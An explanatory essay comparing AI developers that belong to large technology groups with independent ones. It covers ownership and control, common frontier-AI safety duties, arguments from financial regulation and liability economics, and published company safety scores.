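# Should AI developers inside large technology groups carry the same safety duties as independent ones?

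## Which AI developers belong to large technology groups, and which only depend on them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the largest and most capable AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computing used to train them. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations.

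Some of these companies belong to large technology groups. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is part of Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, a video site and a cloud business that rents out computers over the internet. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no such parent, but they train their models on large technology companies' computers, sell through those companies, and have them among their biggest shareholders.

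Governments have begun to put safety duties on frontier developers. Whether developers inside large technology groups should carry the same duties as independent ones depends first on which developers belong to which groups and on what "the same duties" means.

### What a frontier developer needs

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the model's output is noise. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the computers adjust the weights to favour the attempts that worked.

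All of this takes a great deal of arithmetic. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or some 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of them would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice because they always run below it. The developer then needs more chips to run the finished model for its customers.

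Very few companies can afford to build frontier AI systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of one system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten firms in the United States that build them. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was spending roughly $1 billion a month with almost no direct revenue, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*.

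Money alone does not produce data centres, so developers also sign long contracts for computing power. Anthropic's funding statement, which the Singaporean state investor GIC carries on its website, lists up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. (A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.)

Large technology groups also distribute AI models. Many businesses already have an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can buy a model through it, with the cloud company keeping a fee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that such sales made up about 44% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

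A developer inside a large group can get capital, computing and customers from its parent, while one outside has to get them by contract, often from a company that sells a rival model.

### Affiliated, independent and dependent developers

An affiliated developer is part of a large cloud or platform company, or such a company controls it. An independent developer is one that no other company controls. Many independent developers are also dependent, meaning they rely on a large cloud or platform company for capital, computing power or distribution. Control here means the power to direct another company's decisions, which is not the same as owning shares. Different bodies of law test for control differently.

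Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that depends heavily on large technology groups without belonging to one. When it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of it, all in non-voting shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns investors that these companies may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

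OpenAI has something like a parent. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the entire board of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace any director at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But the Foundation runs no cloud or platform, so for the purpose of safety duties the two are better treated as one independent developer than as a subsidiary and its owner. (The same goes for the founders' company at Anthropic.) Microsoft is a large minority shareholder, with 24% in September 2026 according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

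TechCrunch, as relayed by Infobae, reports that Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in October 2025, while OpenAI maintains that its nonprofit has controlled the business all along. They probably mean different things by "control". OpenAI is referring to the power to appoint directors. TechCrunch seems to mean what Microsoft could insist on by contract, since the same passage discusses the loosening of Microsoft's exclusive arrangements. A law based on control will therefore have to specify which kind counts.

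xAI has moved from one class to the other. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI in exchange for shares. In May Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", leaving only the AI products of SpaceX, a statement that appears in Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. In July the company's account on the social network X announced a new name, SpaceXAI, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. A new name does not prove that the old legal entity is gone. For classification it hardly matters, since a division of SpaceX and a subsidiary of SpaceX are both affiliated.

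SpaceX has more or less become a cloud or platform company. It gained the social network X when it acquired xAI, because Musk had already merged X into xAI in 2025, and it now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. The group may grow further. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late November that draws on the Financial Times, Parekh (2026) describes negotiations over a merger of SpaceX with the carmaker Tesla.

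The remaining cases are simpler, and the table gives the position of each firm in late 2026, with earlier dates where they matter.

| Developer | Position | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, which Alphabet owns | Affiliated |
| Meta's AI laboratories | In-house teams of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Affiliated |
| Microsoft's own model team | In-house team; Microsoft also resells Claude and holds shares in OpenAI | Affiliated |
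| Amazon's own model team | In-house team that makes the Nova models; Amazon also holds shares in Anthropic | Affiliated |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX since early 2026 | Affiliated |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board; Microsoft supplies computing and holds a minority stake | Independent and dependent |
| Anthropic | The founders' company and a trust hold control; Amazon and Google supply computing, resell Claude and hold non-voting shares | Independent and dependent |
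| Mistral | French company; the chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025; sells partly through the large clouds | Independent, less dependent |
| Safe Superintelligence | Small laboratory that the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024; agreed in 2025 to use Google's chips | Independent and dependent |

Some firms here may not be frontier developers in the legal sense. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used to develop a model, so outsiders cannot be sure that any single model from Mistral, Safe Superintelligence or the in-house teams at Microsoft and Amazon has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

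The labels also describe developers, and a large technology group can back several of them. Amazon trains its own models, owns part of Anthropic and, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, holds roughly 5% of OpenAI. In his commentary *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) regards such stakes as hedges on the groups' internal AI work and guesses that the groups avoid taking control only because it would raise red flags. Whatever the motive, a rule for affiliated developers would cover Amazon's Nova team but not Anthropic or OpenAI, in which Amazon has invested far more publicly.

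A technology group can also depend on the developer it supplies. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. A supplier with that much at stake has reasons to keep its customer happy, and may also have reasons not to ask awkward questions about how the customer runs its models.

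### The usual safety duties

Laws and proposals for frontier AI differ in detail, but most draw on the same short list of duties. In plain words, a developer may have to do the following:

- Publish a safety framework. This is a document in which the developer states in advance which dangers it will test its models for, what result would be too dangerous, and what it would do then.
- Assess the risks of each model, which mostly means testing it. Could it help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network? Could it get around its developer's own controls?
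- Publish a report when it releases a model, with the test results and the safeguards.
- Report incidents. If a thief copies the weights, or a model causes serious harm, the developer tells a public authority within a fixed time.
- Protect the model weights. Whoever has a copy can run the model, and can strip out safeguards that the developer trained into it.
- Oversee internal use. Developers put new models to work on their own programming and research, sometimes months before any customer sees them, and a model can do damage there too.

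SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, is an early example of such duties in proposed legislation. It would have required developers to submit plans for testing their models and preventing "critical harms", meaning certain events with mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if their failure to take that care led to a critical harm.

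A developer can largely test a model and publish the results by itself, whether or not it belongs to a group. It may need others to protect the weights, because another company may own the data centre where they are stored, employ its guards and hold the passwords. Overseeing internal use raises a similar difficulty inside a group, where "internal" could mean the few hundred people who built the model or every employee of the parent. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to cover such matters by addressing a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret research methods and whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff.

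### Three meanings of "identical obligations"

People who call for the same rules for everyone can mean at least three different things, and someone can easily agree with one and reject another.

"The same safety duties" may mean the same coverage trigger, which is the fact that brings a developer under the law, such as the computing behind a model or the developer's revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, over one based on training compute. Their main evidence is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047 but outperformed many frontier models at programming. This is a good argument against a compute trigger, but a spending trigger raises a problem that a compute trigger mostly avoids. Somebody has to decide whether to count the developer's spending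 or the whole group's, and for an affiliated developer the two figures may be very far apart.

They may instead mean that every developer the law covers should have the same duties. That is a separate choice from which developers to cover, since a legislature could cover every frontier developer and still require more of some than of others. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately separate the two choices, arguing for a particular kind of trigger for coverage but leaving open whether the resulting duties should be light or strict.

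Or they may mean the same practical effect, which is the most demanding meaning and also the vaguest. "Effect" could refer to cost, and a duty that occupies ten lawyers is trivial for Alphabet but a serious burden for a laboratory with fifty employees. It could also refer to safety, in which case the duty has to leave the public equally well protected from both developers. A law might equalize cost but not safety, or the reverse.

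Suppose a law requires every company that trains a model above 10^26 operations to protect its weights and to report a theft within three days of learning of it. Developer A is a unit of a cloud company. Developer B is independent and rents space in the same cloud company's data centre. Both train models above the threshold, so they have the same duties. An intruder then copies both sets of weights, and the cloud company's security staff notice. A knows within the hour, because the security staff are its own colleagues. B learns of the theft only when the cloud company tells it, which may be the same day or, if their contract doesn't cover notification, some weeks later. Both developers comply fully with the law, but the authority may hear from A weeks before it hears from B.

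Suppose the law also requires a company to have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue before it is covered, and counts each company separately. The cloud company has put A in a separate subsidiary but sells A's model under its own name, so A has almost no revenue on its books. B sells directly and has $2 billion in yearly revenue. The law now covers only B, although the trigger is worded the same for both developers.

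## What are the arguments for and against identical duties?

The simplest case for identical duties starts from the model. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so whoever owns the company that trained it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Safety duties exist to reduce the danger from frontier models.
2. The danger of a model depends on what it can do.
3. Ownership of the developer does not change what the model can do.
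4. Developers of equally capable models should therefore carry the same duties, whether or not they belong to a large group.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post about a California bill that became law in 2025, applies this reasoning to size. The bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the post objects: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it." (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) The post argues that the bill's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, but this particular objection is about consistency. If a legislature is worried about what models can do, it has no obvious reason to base duties on the developer's revenue or, by the same logic, on who owns the developer.

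Ball and Ramakrishnan would dispute the claim that the danger depends only on a model's capabilities, since stolen research methods and sabotage by staff are dangers too. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a very capable autonomous model may lack dangerous biological knowledge that a much weaker model has.

These examples show that duties should cover a developer's conduct as well as its models. But an independent developer can hire a saboteur as easily as Google can, so ownership matters only if belonging to a group changes that conduct, or if the group's other activities make the same conduct more dangerous.

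### "Same activity, same risk, same regulation"

Financial regulators have faced a similar dispute. Banks complained when payment apps and online lenders began to offer the same services as banks without following all the same rules. The banks' slogan was "same activity, same risk, same regulation", meaning that firms that provide the same service and create the same risk should follow the same rules, so that none has an unfair advantage. For AI, the activity would be training a frontier model, and everyone who does it would carry the same duties.

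Restoy (2021) writes in *Fintech regulation* that the banking industry often advocates this approach. For example, in BBVA's *Fintech regulation*, an economist at the Spanish bank calls for "a level playing field for all providers". Banks gain if their new competitors have to follow more rules, or if they themselves can follow fewer, but that doesn't make them wrong.

Restoy, who then chaired the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation that serves central banks), thinks supporters of identical duties are wrong about much regulation. He argues that governments regulate finance mainly to keep the system stable, keep markets honest and protect consumers. In his view, equal competition matters less than these goals, and regulators should pursue it only where it doesn't endanger them.

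His main objection concerns firms that do several things at once. A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at any moment, and lends the money out for years. A firm that only held customers' money in cash could always repay it, and a firm that lent only its owners' money would have no depositors to repay. When one firm does both, many customers may ask for their money on the same day and find that the bank has lent it. A rule about deposits and a separate rule about loans would miss this danger, because it lies in the combination. The argument can be put as follows:

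1. Some combinations of activities create risks that none of the activities creates alone.
2. Rules written for one activity at a time cannot deal with those risks.
3. Preventing serious risks matters more than equal competition.
4. Firms that combine such activities may therefore need rules that their more specialised competitors do not.

Restoy accepts that this leads to unequal treatment. Because supervisors look at the finances of the whole group, a banking group's subsidiary may take no deposits and still carry burdens that an independent firm in the same business does not. He argues that the financial crisis of 2007–09 strengthened the case for group-wide supervision, since it showed that losses in side businesses could bring down a whole banking group. But he wants the subsidiary's own requirements to reflect how much it adds to the group's risk.

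He also considers the two ways of making the rules equal. A regulator could apply the bank rules to everyone, but this would burden firms that don't create the risk and mostly protect the banks from competition. Or it could split the bank rules into a set for each activity, but these wouldn't cover the combination of activities. He concludes that regulators should rely "more, and not less" on rules for whole firms, including the large technology companies.

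How much of this applies to AI depends on whether a group can combine activities in a similarly dangerous way. One plausible example is a group that trains a frontier model, runs a cloud on which hospitals and banks depend, and uses the model to administer the cloud. A fault in the model could then shut down services that have nothing to do with AI. Restoy mentions cloud services as a business where large technology platforms might need special rules to keep their systems running.

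This would justify extra duties concerning the cloud, but not stricter duties in general. Running a cloud is no reason for Google to test whether a model can help with biological weapons more thoroughly than Anthropic does. The slogan also leaves more room for such extra duties than its critics sometimes admit. Under it, regulation should be the same where the activity *and the risk* are the same, and in Restoy's example the risk is different.

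### Would unequal duties just lead to restructuring?

Another argument for identical duties is that companies could avoid unequal ones. If the law treats affiliated developers more strictly than independent ones, and companies can change their legal structure cheaply, some will do so to escape the stricter rules. For example, a group might move its AI laboratory into a company that it funds and supplies but doesn't formally control, which would make the public no safer.

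Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a version of this objection to their own spending trigger, in which a developer divides its spending among several companies so that none reaches the limit. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making shareholders answer for a company's debts. Labour law can treat closely linked employers as one, and banking law has tests for companies under common control. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt to hide one would probably be obvious.

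That is a fair answer to crude evasion, but it is less convincing where the new structure has a real commercial purpose, as Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic may well have. Identical duties would also leave an incentive to restructure, as long as the law has a threshold. *More on SB 53* points out that a large company can stay outside the California rules by licensing and customising somebody else's model instead of training its own. Giving identical duties to all companies that train models wouldn't prevent that.

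### Stricter duties for developers in large groups

The argument for stricter duties on affiliated developers usually starts with distribution. A faulty model does more harm if more people use it, and a group with a billion users can give them all a new model in one software update, which may leave little time to notice a problem. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) makes the equivalent point about financial services, where large technology companies can grow very quickly because they already have users, data about them, and networks that become more useful as more people join.

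An independent developer can also have enormous reach. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users while OpenAI was independent, and Anthropic reaches many businesses through other companies' cloud services. A laboratory inside a large group may release a research model that almost nobody uses. If fast distribution is the danger, the law could tie the extra duties to the number of users or the speed of the release, which would cover both kinds of developer.

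A second worry is commercial pressure from the parent company, which has spent a great deal on data centres and wants products to sell. The parent also appoints the head of the laboratory, who can't keep refusing to release a model. An independent developer's board can refuse a customer or a minority shareholder. An affiliated laboratory's management has less power to resist, so the laboratory needs firmer outside rules.

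But independent developers are under pressure too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an industry-wide race for market share. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at roughly 75 times its latest annual revenue and Anthropic at about 30 times, prices that make sense only if the companies win a very large market. A parent company may even encourage restraint, since Alphabet, for example, has a search business and a reputation to lose if Gemini causes a disaster. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, states that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Presumably at least one of the three is independent. Belonging to a group changes where the pressure comes from, but it is much less clear that it increases the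 total pressure.

Large groups also have conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models alongside their own, which they could favour. *How to Regulate Big Tech?* (Kutler, 2021) quotes Restoy as contemplating limits, or even bans, on technology companies selling their own products on platforms they own. Restoy offers these as rules to protect competition, though, and a customer steered towards Gemini instead of Claude hasn't necessarily received a more dangerous model.

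A conflict of interest over safety would be more like the theft in the earlier example, where the cloud company's security staff discover that an intruder has copied two developers' weights. They might investigate their own laboratory gently, or be slow to tell its competitor. The sensible remedy for the delay is to require the cloud company to notify its customers. Stricter model testing at the affiliated laboratory would not shorten the delay.

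### Lighter duties for small developers

Some of the cost of a safety duty is fixed. A developer has to write a safety framework, employ people who can test for biological and cyber risks, and keep lawyers who know the reporting deadlines. It needs most of this whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Identical duties can burden small firms far more than large ones. In an invented example, compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $200 million, but 0.005% for one with $200 billion. If both firms would otherwise make a 10% profit on sales, the small firm loses half of its $20 million profit and the large firm loses one two-thousandth of its $20 billion. That prospect might deter some founders from starting a company.

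Ball and Ramakrishnan make this case for start-ups. They would set their spending trigger high, for example at $1 billion a year, partly to leave smaller companies free to experiment. A high trigger would also let regulators, who have few technical experts, concentrate on the companies that matter most.

The example is less worrying once it includes what frontier developers spend, because revenue is a poor measure of what a young AI company can afford. A firm with $200 million in revenue could easily be spending $1 billion a year on research and computing, with investors covering the difference. The $10 million would then be 1% of its spending. A laboratory with no product has no revenue, so any cost would be infinitely large as a share of revenue, even if the laboratory had billions in the bank.

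If safety duties applied only above a training-compute threshold, small firms might not need a special exemption. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high enough threshold would exempt small developers automatically. That worked well as long as more training compute was the main way to get a more capable model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) treats this assumption as specific to one period of AI development. If a small firm can make a dangerous model with much less compute, the threshold will exempt it despite the danger.

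*More on SB 53* raises further objections to exempting firms by revenue, at least where the law counts all of a company's revenue and not only what it earns from AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of these trained a frontier model, it would face the full set of duties, while a start-up that trained the same model would not. The post concedes that hardly any of them are likely to try. A sharp threshold can also discourage growth, as the post says of a French rule that applies to firms with fifty employees. Large companies can also pay small exempt ones to do the regulated work. However, counting all revenue can make it harder for a rich group to pass off its laboratory as a small business, an advantage the post doesn't discuss.

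### Do identical duties protect the incumbents?

People who worry about small developers often make a stronger claim, that uniform duties entrench the companies already on top:

1. Compliance has a large fixed cost.
2. A fixed cost hurts small and new firms more than large ones.
3. Some of the small firms therefore leave the market, merge with larger ones or never start.
4. The large groups end up with less competition than they had before the law.

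*More on SB 53* criticises the exemption but grants that sparing small firms arguably stops the law from becoming a "moat" for incumbents. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a high spending threshold to reduce the pressure towards concentration. Restoy notes that licences already act as a barrier to entry in finance, and he thinks only a more important goal can justify such a barrier.

Large firms could also influence the rules. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, would bind every frontier developer to the rules of a single self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency. A common criticism of such bodies is that industry will capture them, which the proposal relies on the design of the organisation's governance to prevent. If the largest developers did capture it, they could write uniform rules that suit companies with large compliance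 departments.

The mechanism is plausible, but neither *More on SB 53* nor Ball and Ramakrishnan measure it; both infer it from how the costs are structured. The French example is about harm caused by a threshold, so if anything it supports uniform rules.

Identical duties would probably have little effect on who can compete if they were like those now common in frontier AI laws. Another $10 million is small next to the cost of building a frontier system, so it is unlikely to stop someone who wants to compete with OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options, from publishing information to the kind of control that governments exercise over nuclear power stations, with site licences and continuous inspection. Identical duties as heavy as those for nuclear power stations could easily decide who stays in the business.

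### Stricter duties for developers with few assets

Another argument, from the economics of accidents, supports treating some small independent developers more strictly than large groups. It draws particularly on Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell's simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. Since the person can't lose more than $30,000, the threat of a lawsuit deters them only as much as if the damage were $30,000.

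If an accident would do more harm than a developer's assets could cover, the developer's expected cost is less than the expected harm. Suppose an accident would do $20 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A developer with $2 billion in assets expects to pay only 1% of that, or $20 million a year, and the victims bear the other $180 million.

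Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of an accident by spending $30 million a year on better security. This would be well worth the money for society, because it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Whether the developer will spend the money depends on its assets and on the type of liability. Strict liability makes a firm pay whenever it causes harm, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care, which here means failing to buy the better security.

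| Developer's assets | Yearly expected payment without better security | Saving from better security, strict liability | Saving from better security, negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |

The developer with $20 billion buys the security under either rule because it saves the developer more than $30 million. The developer with $2 billion doesn't buy it under either rule, and the one with $4 billion buys it only under the negligence rule, where taking proper care frees it from all liability. Shavell proves more generally that under strict liability, firms with more assets take more care and firms with very few assets take none. He also proves that a negligence rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

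A firm with few assets can also end up in a business it should have stayed out of. If the model earns $50 million a year and better security isn't available, the developer with $2 billion in assets will go ahead because it expects to pay only $20 million for accidents, even though the expected harm is $200 million. It also has little reason to insure itself voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium for $20 billion of cover would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on others.

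Software makes it easier for a company with few assets to cause large harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) gives the example of young companies that sell automated legal help. Such a company can serve thousands of people at little cost, but if its system makes the same mistake for all of them, the company may be unable to pay for even a fraction of the damage.

Trout tries to work out which frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. That figure is roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover, not a prediction of how much harm an AI accident would do. He considers bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but entirely plausible for many start-ups. His figures are from July 2025 and some are badly out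 of date. xAI, for instance, is now part of SpaceX. Even then, he thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise more money to pay such a bill, so the judgment-proof argument probably applies better to smaller laboratories than to those two.

Trout also came to doubt that this is the industry's main problem, although it was central to his earlier work and he works for an AI insurance company. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Shavell's basic model counts only what a firm owns now and leaves out future profits, which may matter far more to a founder who expects to run one of the most valuable companies in the world. The prospect of those profits could make the founder more careful, because there is more to lose, or less careful, because coming second in the race looks worse than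 risking an accident.

If the problem is real, a law could require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for the worst case. His example is a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Shavell (2005) repeats in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may wrongly keep firms with few assets out of an activity.

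Compulsory insurance burdens new entrants less, and Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommended it for frontier developers, with a cap on liability set well above what they could pay themselves. It works well if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the developer may become less careful because the insurer pays for accidents.

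Shavell's other remedy is to regulate safety directly. A rule requiring developers to protect their model weights applies whether or not they could pay for the harm caused by a theft. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it causes.

This may not justify stricter duties for poor developers, but it suggests that legislatures should be slow to exempt them. Under identical duties, a rich developer has reason to be careful both because the law requires it and because it could lose its own money, while a poor one has mainly the legal requirement. This complicates the argument from compliance costs, because the small firms that would most like an exemption often have the least to lose in court. A legislature could reduce the conflict by sparing them some of the paperwork while still requiring them to test their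 models and protect the weights.

### A rich parent can own a poor subsidiary

Trout's comparison between large groups and start-ups assumes that the whole group would pay, which the law doesn't guarantee. A company's shareholders, including a parent company, normally lose only what they put into it. If a parent with $500 billion puts its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with $2 billion, and a court holds only the subsidiary liable, the expected harm is $200 million and the expected payment is $20 million, the same as for the start-up. Trout also suggests that Musk's personal wealth made xAI less judgment-proof, but Musk would not ordinarily have had to spend it on xAI's debts.

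There is some evidence that companies respond to this. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 United States Supreme Court decision that made it harder in some parts of the country to make a parent company pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts elsewhere had already protected parents more strongly, so Akey and Appel could compare how subsidiaries in the two areas changed after the decision. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The increase came from lower investment in equipment to reduce pollution, not from higher production, and it occurred mainly at the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory would predict.

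Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes a larger difference, with each extra layer of companies in a group associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because groups with dirty plants may have more layers for other reasons. Neither result transfers directly to AI. Factories pollute every day, whereas the accidents that worry AI regulators would be rare and very public. A parent company might pay to save its reputation after such an accident, even if no court could make it.

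Unlike a separate subsidiary, an in-house team such as Meta's cannot go bankrupt on its own, so Meta itself would be liable for any judgment. A law that made groups move their AI teams into separate companies could therefore weaken the incentive to be careful, unless it also gave victims a claim on the parent. If the parent had to guarantee its subsidiary's debts, its $500 billion would be available to pay damages, and the expected payment would rise from $20 million to the full $200 million.

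## Do developers inside large groups behave differently on safety?

If pressure from a parent company makes a laboratory less careful, affiliated developers should have a visibly worse safety record than independent ones.

Outsiders can't see much of that record, because testing and security happen inside the companies. Three teams have scored developers on the evidence outsiders can get. None of them set out to compare affiliated developers with independent ones, but their published scores are easy to sort that way.

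### Three sets of scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, such as how they assess risks and what their safety frameworks contain. A panel of six academics and the head of an advocacy group set the grades, using public material and an optional company survey. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, which could make its index harsh on the whole industry but gives it no obvious reason to favour either independent developers or those inside large groups.

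Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

Four of the nine are affiliated: Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI. They average 1.21, and the five independent developers average 1.32. DeepSeek counts as independent here because it grew out of a hedge fund, not a cloud or platform company. The difference is tiny, and 110 of the 126 ways to divide the nine companies into groups of four and five give a gap at least this large. The independent developers also vary more, since they take both the top two places and the bottom two.

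*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much each company tells the public. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from training data and energy use to risk tests and whistleblower protection. Seven companies described their own practices in a report, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

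The five affiliated companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta) average 48% across the 15 main areas of this index, and the eight independent ones average 39%. xAI counts as independent this time because SpaceX had not yet bought it. The affiliated companies lead only because of IBM, which scored 93%, while none of the other four scored above 42%. IBM also said its model cost about $10 million in total, so it was not really competing at the frontier.

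In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect the model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that they had met each one. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%.

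Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI are hard to classify as affiliated or independent, because they are not obviously cloud or platform groups and building general-purpose models isn't their main business. Among the other eleven signatories, the six affiliated companies average 58% and the five independent ones average 56%.

These averages depend heavily on a few debatable choices, as the table shows.

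| Scores | Affiliated: average (range) | Independent: average (range) | A different way to sort | New averages: affiliated, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, out of 4.3 | 1.21 (0.65 to 2.01) | 1.32 (0.33 to 2.66) | Count xAI as independent | 1.40, 1.21 |
| Wan and colleagues | 48% (29% to 93%) | 39% (16% to 69%) | Leave out IBM | 37%, 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | 58% (13% to 77%) | 56% (37% to 83%) | Keep only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | 71%, 82% |

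Each change reverses the order and is defensible. xAI had belonged to SpaceX for only five months when the 2026 safety index came out, so the panel was partly grading its conduct as an independent company. The six companies in the last row were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and they are closer than Apple or Stability AI to the kind of company that frontier laws are meant to cover.

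Google DeepMind scores higher than three of the five independent developers in the safety index, which is evidence against the claim that affiliated developers are always worse. But with so few companies, a moderate effect of ownership could easily go undetected.

### Other differences between the companies

The best evidence against affiliated developers comes from the leading American companies. In the safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 1.33. The other two studies found a similar gap. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI 60% for what they publish about risks, Amazon 40%, and Google and Meta 20% each. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models for testing.

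This pattern still rests on two companies, and two picked at random from five would be the top two one time in ten. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, and both companies began with the declared aim of making advanced AI safe. Their scores may have more to do with that shared history than with the lack of a parent company. Mistral, which also has no parent company, finished last.

Among Chinese developers the pattern disappears. Alibaba Cloud scored almost exactly the same as the independent Z.ai and well above the independent DeepSeek.

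The failing grades track company age more closely than ownership. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all date from 2023, whereas the top three companies started between 2010 and 2021. A young company has had less time to write policies and hire people to carry them out. It may also cut back on safety work to catch up faster.

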